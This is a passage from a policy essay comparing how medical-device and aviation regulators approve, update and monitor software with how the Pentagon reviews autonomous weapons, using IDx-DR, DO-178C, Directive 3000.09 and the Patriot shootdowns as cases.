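The indication includes, without qualification, groups that the trial tested only in small numbers. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 1.6 percent of the participants were Asian, or about 14 people, and 7.1 percent had type 1 diabetes. Including these groups may be reasonable, because the disease damages the retina in similar ways in different people, but the evidence for these patients depends more on that similarity than on measurement.

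Regulators can also draw the boundary in different places. When the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR, the indication still named only the NW400 camera. The FDA-cleared indication for EyeArt, a rival product, lists three cameras. The European labelling from Digital Diagnostics allows images from digital retinal cameras in general. The boundary therefore reflects the evidence a regulator wanted as well as how the software performs.

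### Off-label use

The indication does not stop an American doctor from using IDx-DR on a 15-year-old, which doctors call off-label use. In 1997 Congress amended the device law to specify that it does not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition or disease.

The company has less freedom than the doctor. If it promotes the device for children without new authorization, the FDA can treat the device as illegally marketed. The company can answer some questions about unapproved uses, and under FDA guidance from January 2025 it may send doctors scientifically sound studies of those uses, with suitable disclosures. The doctor still faces other checks, such as malpractice suits, hospital rules and insurers who refuse to pay.

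This freedom is useful because companies rarely run trials on small groups of patients, and a doctor who treats a child may have no approved device. Risa Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins tested IDx-DR on 310 people aged 5 to 21 in a study published in 2021. It correctly cleared 79 percent of those without the disease, about ten points fewer than in the adult trial. It detected six of the seven with the disease, a result compatible with a true sensitivity from 42 to nearly 100 percent. In a later trial by the same group, every young patient offered the software completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22 percent of those given the usual referral to a specialist. A doctor could reasonably decide to use the software on a child despite its uncertain accuracy, because the child might otherwise not be tested.

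That reasoning depends on a doctor who knows the patient, wants the right answer and can send doubtful cases to a specialist. An officer who uses a weapon outside its tested conditions imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it, and a second opinion after the strike can't help them.

### How much accuracy is lost

Clarisse de Vries and colleagues (2023) studied a change of equipment rather than the change of patients in Wolf's study. They ran commercial breast-screening software on past mammograms from a British region where it was new. At its preset threshold, the software would have recalled 48 percent of the women for further tests, compared with the screening service's 5 percent. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced this to 13 percent. Then the mammography machines received a software update, and the recall rate roughly tripled until the researchers set a new threshold.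 A label naming only the model of machine would not have revealed the update.

In a 2022 review of 86 algorithms for reading medical images, Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng found that 81 percent did worse on data from outside the institutions that had supplied their training data. About a quarter lost at least 0.10 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, a drop often large enough to cast doubt on whether a test is still useful.

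But accuracy does not always fall much when a system is used on a new population. In a 2025 study, Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues compared eight retinal screening systems on about 200,000 visits to the screening programme in north-east London, where many patients are Black or South Asian. The systems detected between 84 and 99 percent of cases that might need treatment, and each system's accuracy was largely consistent across ethnic groups. The choice of product therefore affected accuracy more than a patient's ethnic group did, which could only be established by testing the systems on the programme's own patients.

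### The directive's limits on time and area

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that requires the senior reviews, sets conditions at two levels. The first level covers a single attack, which must stay within the commander's limits on time, area and other conditions. If it can't, the weapon must stop or ask the operator.

Engineers can build many of these conditions into the weapon. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for two hours needs a clock, a navigation system and a rule that disables its warhead outside the boundary. An enemy who jams satellite navigation can make the drone lose track of the boundary, so it also needs a limit on how uncertain its position may become before it stops. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone cannot receive instructions from the operator, and the only permitted action is to stop.

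Limits on time and area give the recognizer fewer chances to make a mistake, though they do not make it more accurate. If it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake among n independent vehicles is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a commander who shrinks the area so the drone passes 50 civilian vehicles instead of 500 cuts that chance from 39 percent to about 5 percent. Human judgment before the attack can therefore reduce the risk, even if the commander does not understand the software. But the commander still relies on an error rate that holds in that area.

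The second level is the weapon's intended use. The directive applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout their life. It also requires the senior commanders who run operations to use these weapons in line with their design, testing, certification, training, doctrine and approval. In this respect a commander is more like a pilot than a doctor, because the conditions bind the user.

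Pilots, however, have the advantage of a single manual section, approved by an authority, that lists their limits. The directive requires no such document. Its rule on when a modified weapon needs a new senior review comes closest to listing what one would cover, naming the algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. The directive also lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, so a weapon could enter service before three officials had agreed on any of these points.

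### An envelope for a vehicle recognizer

The table below shows how a programme might write an indication for the radar recognizer in the same form as the one for IDx-DR. All the military entries are invented. The last two columns show whether a commander could check each condition at the time of use and whether an enemy could alter it.

| Field | IDx-DR | Radar recognizer | Can the commander check? | Can an enemy alter it? |
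|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Health care provider | Operator who has passed the course | Yes | No |
| What it detects | More than mild retinopathy | One model of truck-mounted radar, antenna raised | Only through intelligence reports | Yes, by covering or rebuilding the truck |
| What it examines | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | Vehicles on open farmland with little civilian traffic | Partly, from maps and recent images | Yes, by moving into a town |
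| Equipment | Topcon NW400 | One infrared camera, 500 to 1,500 metres above the ground | Yes | Partly, by forcing the drone higher |
| Image quality | Sharp colour photographs | No snow, fog or smoke | At launch | Partly, with smoke |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, visual symptoms, earlier retinal treatment | Areas with decoys or hospitals | Only those already known | Yes, by placing new decoys |
| Not to be used for | Other eye diseases, diagnosing diabetes | Other vehicles, people, judging proportionality | Yes | No |
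| If there is no clear result | Retest or refer | Do not attack; ask the operator | Yes, before launch | Partly, by jamming the link |

The commander can check the conditions that the force controls: the operator's training, the camera and the purpose of the mission. These are worth writing down because people do misuse equipment under pressure. But the enemy largely controls the conditions that most affect whether the software recognizes the right object.

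A commander with fresh images can see if the radar has moved into a town, where the approval no longer applies, and can choose another weapon or wait. A new coat of paint or a heated dummy is worse, because the scene still looks like open farmland with a radar in it and meets every condition the commander can check. The monitor may not detect the change either, since a good decoy is designed to resemble the training images.

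De Cacqueray and colleagues include decoys in 10 percent of the images in most of their data sets and in 40 percent of the images used to test robustness. They also recommend training the network against deliberate deception and updating it as the enemy changes tactics. But the customer may keep the details of its missions secret even from the developer, who then has to guess the conditions of use. They assign their hypothetical network the lowest assurance level, E, because it only informs a human operator and their assessment finds no safety effect. DO-178C sets no objectives at that level, even if many strikes rely on the network's output.

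Secrecy also affects who can use the finished envelope. A medical company publishes its device's indication so that doctors and patients can see when the device is unsuitable. If an army published the conditions in the table, an enemy could put itself outside them by lowering its antenna and moving into town. The army therefore has good reason to classify them, but then civilians and foreign investigators can't tell whether a particular strike met the conditions the testers approved.

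## Control of changes after approval

An approval covers one version of a product and one set of conditions. Software makers keep releasing new versions to correct faults, support new equipment or block attacks, and someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Civil regulators let the maker carry out small changes alone but review large ones before they reach users. The Pentagon's directive also distinguishes small changes from large ones, but does not make clear who decides whether a change is small or large.

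### One number in the spoiler software

Under DO-178C, developers keep a baseline, an approved and recorded set of requirements, code and tests that they may change only through a formal procedure. Anyone who notices a fault writes a problem report. The team then corrects the fault or assesses its effect on safety and explains why it can stay, so airliners fly with known software faults.

Suppose an airline reports that the ground spoilers rise late on wet runways. The software waits for eight matching sensor readings, a tenth of a second apart, before it registers that the wheels are turning. A programmer could change the 8 to a 3, which would save half a second, or about 35 metres of runway at landing speed.

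The engineers first carry out a change impact analysis to find out what else the new number would affect. They trace the line of code to a derived requirement, which the safety engineers accepted because requiring several readings protects against a noisy sensor. Suppose the sensor takes 36,000 readings an hour and wrongly indicates turning wheels once in 1,000 readings, independently each time. In flight with the spoilers armed, three false readings in a row would occur about 36,000 × 0.001³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or once in 28,000 hours. That exceeds the limit for a catastrophic failure, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Five in a row would occur only 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ times per hour, so the engineers could settle on five and still save 0.3 seconds. They would first have to check that false readings don't come in bursts, because the calculation assumes they are independent.

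The analysis also covers functions that nobody meant to change. If the thrust reversers use the same "on the ground" signal, pilots could now use them earlier too. Engineers also check the effects on timing, memory and any data that other parts of the program read.

Reviewers then examine the new requirement and the new line of code, with the independence required at level A. Testers add a test in which the spoilers stay down after four readings and rise after the fifth. They also repeat old tests, called regression tests, to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. The impact analysis shows which tests to repeat, though a company with automated tests may repeat them all. The new version gets its own part number and a new baseline.

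### Minor and major changes to an aircraft

Under 14 CFR 21.93, a change to a type design is minor if it has no "appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Other changes are major, with separate rules for noise and emissions. A company can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting data to the agency. The company must show the FAA that an aircraft with a major change still complies. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the company needs a new type certificate.

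A change is classed by its effect on airworthiness, not by the size of the edit. Changing one digit alters when the spoilers rise, but rewriting a thousand lines of a maintenance display may have no appreciable effect on airworthiness. "Appreciable" is open to argument, but EASA's guidance is firmer about software. Any change to the executable code of level A or B software is normally major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that earlier tests already covered. If the original tests covered every number of readings from four to ten, replacing eight with five might qualify for this exception.

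Classification also depends on the right officials hearing about the change, and Boeing did not tell the FAA's training specialists when it expanded MCAS.

### When a device maker has to ask again

A company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before it makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The company itself decides whether a change requires a new clearance and records its reasons, which FDA inspectors can read later.

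FDA guidance from 2017 explains how companies should decide whether a software change needs a new clearance. A company doesn't need one for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification. It probably does if the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The company has to compare the new version with the last one the FDA cleared, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise it could make ten changes, each too small to need a clearance, and end up with a different device.

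For a device with premarket approval, such as a public defibrillator, the company must file a supplement with the FDA before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. A new use or a major redesign normally requires clinical data. Other supplements get a shorter review, and the company can introduce some safety improvements, such as a stronger warning, while the FDA is still reviewing the supplement. Changes with no effect on safety or effectiveness go into an annual report.

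These rules suit a product that changes every year or two. A company could retrain a neural network every month, and almost any retraining could affect clinical performance. The company would then spend much of its time preparing submissions, or leave patients with an older, less accurate version.

### Predetermined change control plans

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the device law. It allows the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new 510(k) or supplement, provided it follows the plan.

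The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Suppose the maker of a retinal screening program wants to retrain it every year and add a second model of camera. Its plan would have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists these two changes, in enough detail for the FDA to judge them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect and label new photographs, keep the test images away from the developers, retrain the network and test it. It includes the scores a new version must reach, and explains how clinics will receive the update and learn what has changed.
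- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of both together. Training on photographs from the second camera could, for example, make the network worse on photographs from the first.

If a new version misses its target scores, the company can't release it under the plan, and it generally can't lower those targets without returning to the FDA. Every change has to keep the device within its intended use, so this company could not use its plan to start detecting glaucoma. Section 515C also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, which prevents a company from selling a poor product on the promise of improving it. A competitor can cite only the FDA-reviewed version as a predicate, so a chain of equivalence cannot include updates that no regulator examined.

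ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorized in 2025, has such a plan. The software analyses digitized biopsy slides to help estimate how a patient's prostate cancer will develop. Under the plan, the company can add slide scanner models without a new submission for each. This change is fairly easy to test because the company can scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the results.

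Plans for repeated retraining are harder to get right. Suppose a substandard version has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. If the developers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A protocol therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts or a supply of new test images.

### Modified weapons under the directive

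US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies a similar idea to autonomous weapons that have already passed senior review. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, putting it outside the approval's scope.

The directive neither defines "substantially" nor names anyone to decide whether a change meets that standard. In practice the decision starts with the armed service that owns the weapon, because the services are responsible for submitting weapons for review. A working group of Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service asks. Aircraft and device makers also make the first judgment about their own changes, but they work under more detailed criteria, and an outside agency can inspect their records. The directive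 calls for documentation when a service decides that a weapon is in an exempt category, but not when it decides that a change is too small to need review.

The directive doesn't mention retraining either. Retraining a recognizer can change millions of weights that determine what it recognizes, while leaving the code and the network's design untouched. A service could describe the result as the same algorithm with new numbers, similar to EASA's exception for a parameter. But engineers can test one parameter across its whole range, which they can't do for millions of weights at once.

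The directive's text partly supports both readings. Testers must confirm that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which implies that new data changes the algorithm. But requiring fast reprogramming would be odd if two rounds of senior review had to follow every time. The most workable reading is that retraining the drone to recognize the same radar on the same kind of farmland stays within the approval, while training it to recognize a second type of radar changes the target set and falls outside the approval.

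Retraining against a new kind of decoy is the most difficult case, because a change in expected countermeasures is one of the five grounds for a new review, and this is also the update commanders will want most urgently.

Even a change that needs no senior review must be tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Much of the detail in the testing rules concerns operating states, which for a drone might include searching, attacking and returning. A new state needs extra tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. However, a retrained recognizer can have the same states and still mistake different vehicles for radars than it did before. The general duty to carry out "appropriate" testing covers this case, but a programme could meet that duty by testing on 50 images or on 3,000 vehicles.

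### Three Pentagon documents from 2026

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, sets a much faster pace than these reviews do. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to make the latest commercial models available to troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. By comparison, the FDA aims to decide on an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days of review, which start after the company has finished its tests.

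Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. The senior reviews are required by a directive, not a statute, and the directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive them. It is unclear from the strategy whether the new board could also waive them. If Congress passes the Senate committee's proposal to put the review process into law, the board will not be able to waive it.

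The 30-day target mainly concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, rather than the image recognizer in a drone. But one of the strategy's projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters, and a new model could then change those proposals without senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

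The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction approved on 31 August, covers nearly all of the department's software. It also favours speed, but it requires better records and more checks. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a programmer had a commercial model write part of a targeting program, investigators could later identify the model. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

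For software that uses AI in operation, the instruction requires the team to check performance against measurable benchmarks before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Developers must also address recovery, including how to return to an earlier version. These are useful parts of a change control plan, but each part of the department defines its own benchmarks within general standards, and nobody outside the team has to agree beforehand on which changes are acceptable.

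The third document, the counter-drone memo of 28 September, bars the services from reviewing a weapon's safety a second time if its configuration and purpose are unchanged, unless "a material change creates a new risk". The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* carries the official announcement. ExecutiveGov reports that the memo also requires officials to use existing test results and approvals from other services and agencies to speed up their decisions. Repeating an identical review wastes time, and civil companies also reuse old evidence wherever it still applies.

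The wording is a problem when the software has changed. Suppose a retrained model mistakes light aircraft for drones ten times as often as the old one did. The error is more frequent but the risk is not new, so someone reading the wording literally could skip the review. The FDA's software guidance avoids this problem because it covers altered risks as well as new ones. Under DO-178C, a retrained model would also be a new configuration with its own part number, but the announcement does not define "configuration".

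### The cost of waiting

The Pentagon defends speed by arguing that delay also kills people. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, and drones have since flown over military bases in the United States. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction".

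The argument holds only under some conditions, as a rough example shows. Suppose two drones attack a base each week, the current software misses 20 percent of them, and an update would miss 10 percent. Twelve weeks of testing would then let about 2.4 extra drones through. Suppose also that the update has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests would find. Skipping the tests is worse only if that fault would do more harm before anyone noticed it than 48 drones getting through (2.4 / 0.05). The fault probably wouldn't do that much harm at a remote base under constant attack, but it could near an American airport, where it might lead the weapon to fire at an airliner.

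The same calculation gives little support to a general 30-day target. If a new model only writes slightly better summaries, waiting three months for it does little harm.

The memo requires an official who refuses a request to document the reasons and send them to the task force. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The announcement mentions no similar duty for an official who approves a request. Over time, this will probably make approval the easier choice, regardless of the test results.

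Officials could also issue an interim approval after the first 300 error-free trials rather than waiting for all 3,000. The approval could be limited to an area with few civilians, with a person approving each shot, and widened as results arrive. The September memo's provision for conditional and time-limited approvals would allow this.

### A change plan for a military model

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules can keep pace with systems whose data and models keep changing. A plan like the FDA's would be one way to combine frequent updates with prior approval. The directive already seems to allow it, because a modified weapon needs new senior reviews only if it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Senior officials could therefore define that scope to include a list of planned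 updates and the tests each must pass. They would then decide in advance which changes count as substantial, instead of leaving the service to decide later, when it is eager to release the update.

For the radar recognizer, the plan might contain the following entries, all of them invented:

| Entry | Radar recognizer |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on new images of the same radar, from the same camera, over open farmland |
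| Changes that need a new senior review | Other targets, people, towns, or less control for the operator |
| Data | A record of who collected and labelled each image; new test images that the developers never see |
| Pass marks | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles mistaken for radars, with 95 percent confidence; at least as many radars detected as by the version the officials approved |
| Vehicles of special concern | Separate results for ambulances, buses and fuel trucks |
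| Deception | Trials against the latest decoys, run by people who did not build the software |
| Release | A named officer signs; a few units receive the update first; the old version stays available |
| Operators | A notice of what has changed, and practice before use |
| Withdrawal | Return to the old version after a set number of confirmed errors |
| Expiry | One year or 12 updates, whichever comes first |

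Each update has to be compared with the version the officials approved. If it only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, performance could fall by 12 points over 12 updates without any update failing its test.

Operators need to be told about an update even when the scores are unchanged, because two versions can have the same error rate and make different mistakes. If the old version often confused radars with cement mixers, experienced crews will have learned to look twice at cement mixers. If the new version confuses radars with buses instead, that experience will mislead them.

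Such a plan would be expensive. If every monthly update had to pass a test on 3,000 civilian vehicles that the testers had never used before, the programme would need 36,000 a year. Stored images would reduce the cost, but reusing them would make an update more likely to pass by luck. Most programmes would probably update less often, which may be right when no enemy is forcing them to update quickly.

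The entry on withdrawal depends on someone monitoring the weapon's results after release. KJZZ reported that in the Government Accountability Office's review, officials from six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, yet some officials could not say whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment. Senior officials should not approve a plan for a programme when it is unclear whether anyone will monitor it. They would also do well to copy the rule that the product must be good enough before any update, because a service that can reprogram a weapon quickly will be tempted to field a weak version and repair it later.

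A plan can cover fewer of the changes a weapon will need than of those a medical device will need, because a device maker can usually predict its next few changes, while an army can't predict every decoy its enemy will invent. A plan could permit retraining against variations on known tricks, such as a heated dummy in a new shape. A wholly new countermeasure would still need fresh judgment about whether the weapon should be in use at all, and the Pentagon could prepare a fast senior review for such cases. Reviewers would have more time for them if plans covered routine updates.

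Commercial models fit this approach least well. A vendor's new general-purpose model may change the design, training data and behaviour all at once, and the Pentagon may not know how. The FDA expects a plan to describe specific modifications, and a plan to adopt the vendor's next release would not do that. For a narrow task such as extracting map coordinates from written reports, testers could accept any model that passed a fixed test with known answers. They have no such test for a model that proposes which targets to attack and explains why, so each new release would need approval as a new product.

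## Reporting and learning from failures

Engineers can correct only the errors that somebody notices and reports to them. Tests reveal many of these before approval, but a fault that appears once in a million flights, or only in certain patients, is usually discovered in service, if at all. Civil regulators therefore require companies to report failures, and can order corrections based on those reports. The armed forces also investigate failures, but their findings may never reach the people who could correct the weapon.

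### From one Boeing 777 to every 777

In August 2005, a Boeing 777 pitched up near Perth because its computer used data from an accelerometer that had been broken since 2001. A software error allowed this, but it had no effect until a second accelerometer failed. The crew disconnected the autopilot, flew by hand and landed safely, and Australian investigators began to examine the computer. Before the end of the month, the FAA ordered operators to load an earlier version of the software on every US-registered 777. Authorities in other countries normally adopt such orders for their own aircraft.

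Under 14 CFR 21.3 (reprinted in ARSA, 2023), a company that holds a type certificate must tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has caused one of 13 listed occurrences, such as a fire, an engine failure or interference with normal control of the aircraft. It must report within 24 hours of that determination. The rule also covers some defects that have not yet caused any of these occurrences. It exempts failures that the company attributes to improper maintenance or use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), so a company that too readily blames the mechanic or the pilot may leave a real defect unreported.

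Airlines must also report many of the same events to the FAA within 96 hours, so the agency does not depend on the manufacturer alone. It collects reports of in-service failures in one central place (FAA, *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System*, 2024). An engineer can then see that three airlines have each had one odd event with the same part, even though none of them would have thought its own event significant.

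Some dangerous events involve no broken part. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after the pilots misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots are reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty. Engineers and controllers learn from these reports what people misunderstood, which they could not learn from a list of failed components.

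After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticize the FAA, which belongs to that department. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommendations. It cannot order anyone to follow the recommendations, but the FAA must respond to them within 90 days. Nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for manufacturers to cooperate.

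When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may operate an affected aircraft that does not comply. The agency doesn't have to wait for an accident. In 2015 Boeing found in the laboratory that a 787 could lose all its main electrical power if it was left on for 248 days, because the computers controlling its generators would shut down together. The likely reason is a counter that recorded time in hundredths of a second and overflowed at 2³¹, after about 248.6 days. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days until Boeing had new software.

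The whole process can still be too slow, as when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

### Reports on medical devices

The FDA's reporting rules, 21 CFR part 803, place different duties on the companies that make devices and the people who use them:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either if it happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days | To the FDA within 30 days |
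| Hospital or nursing home | To the FDA and the maker within 10 working days | To the maker within 10 working days | Voluntary |
| Doctor's office | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

A maker that has to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to public health has only five working days to report. The last row covers many of the clinics IDx-DR was meant for, so many of the people best placed to notice a problem with it have no duty to report one.

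The FDA publishes the reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, where anyone can look up a device. The agency receives more than two million reports a year. It warns against calculating failure rates from them, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how often people used each device.

A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but it rarely does, because companies usually act first. A recall order binds the company, whereas an airworthiness directive binds the aircraft's operator.

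### A model that is wrong for one group

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic assessment of how this system works for AI. They searched MAUDE for reports on about 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA had authorized from 2010 through 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports, nearly all about a handful of products, and concluded that the system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

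*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, also found adverse event reports for only 5.2 percent of AI devices. Companies had recalled 5.8 percent, so at least some recalled devices had no such report. Both rates were lower than for other 510(k) devices. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice.

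People who report device problems to the FDA must use categories that were mostly designed for hardware. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the standard codes have 27 main categories of device problem, and only one is for software, which covers both ordinary programs and AI. The form has fields for the lot number and whether the device can be returned to the maker for examination. These details are useful for investigating a cracked pump, but examining one copy of a retinal screening program that has become less accurate would reveal nothing unusual, because the program is the same in every clinic.

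Each report also concerns a single event, while a model's failure in one group of patients may be visible only as a higher error rate across many cases. Suppose a retinal program detects 87 percent of cases in most patients but 60 percent in people with type 1 diabetes. A clinic that screens ten people a year with both type 1 diabetes and retinopathy would miss about four of them instead of one. The staff would not know, because all four would go home with a negative result. If an eye specialist found the disease later, it might seem to have developed since the screening. If the specialist reported the missed case, the company could correctly reply that its program is known to miss some. Across 500 such clinics, the program would miss 2,000 patients a year instead of 650, possibly without a single report in MAUDE.

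A fairly small study could find the problem. If experts regraded photographs until they had 50 patients with type 1 diabetes and confirmed retinopathy, the program would probably have detected about 30 of them rather than 43 or 44, and chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap that large. The FDA can order studies after approval for some kinds of device, but the ordinary reporting system doesn't produce such studies. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use.

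### Monitoring weapons after fielding

A military recognizer that mistakes one kind of civilian lorry for a radar would raise the same problem, since each strike might look like a success to the unit that carried it out. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains parts of a system for finding such errors. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the testing of major weapons, is responsible for standards for data collection and monitoring after fielding. The service that owns the weapon has to arrange the monitoring, in coordination with that office and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, to find out when changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for more testing.

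The directive does not define a reportable event or set a reporting deadline comparable to the 24 hours in aviation or the 30 days for medical devices. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the developer about an unintended engagement, though other Pentagon rules cover accidents and civilian harm. The director's AI test manual of December 2024 is probably the closest public document to the standards the directive calls for. There seems to be no public standard devoted to monitoring autonomous weapons after they are fielded. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, leaving fewer people to write such a standard or check that the services follow it.

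### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later judged that they had destroyed eight and probably the ninth. In the other two of their eleven engagements, they shot down allied airplanes, killing the crews.

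On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq might have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

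Within days, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after his instruments warned him that it had locked onto his airplane. No one was hurt.

On 2 April, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018), another battery detected what appeared to be a ballistic missile. There was no missile, and interference between Patriot radars that stood unusually close together probably caused the track. The battery required a person's approval to fire at anti-radiation missiles, but it was set to fire automatically at ballistic ones. When the commander ordered the launchers from "standby" to "ready", two interceptors launched at once. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 nearby and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Nobody had separately approved this shot, as someone had for the Tornado, but in both cases the crew relied on a classification they had no good way of checking.

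In January 2005, the Defense Science Board published a summary of its findings, noting that the friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades and helped the Army examine the shootdowns, said that the software had also misclassified tracks in operational tests. The developers had not fully corrected this problem, and the crews' training did not prepare them for it. People in the Army had therefore known about both weaknesses before the war, but nobody had made sure they were dealt with.

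The board also noted that Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot batteries, so batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Software that was wrong in only one of every million observations would still be wrong several times in such a war. A few dozen test flights could not have ruled out an error rate that low, which made the mistakes seen in exercises more valuable as evidence.

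The board recommended correcting the friend-or-foe system, giving batteries better information about the aircraft around them, and changing the software, displays and training to give crews more control. The Army improved parts of the system and tested more demanding training with Hawley's help. But Hawley still worried in his 2017 paper *Patriot Wars* that crews practised routines instead of learning to recognize when the software might be wrong, and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became expert. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, stays in force after the people who know why it was written have left.

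### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that a general from outside US Central Command, which ran the operation, would lead the Pentagon's investigation. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," Hegseth said.

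By early December, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Democratic senators asked in July for disclosure within a week. In October, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as unstated.

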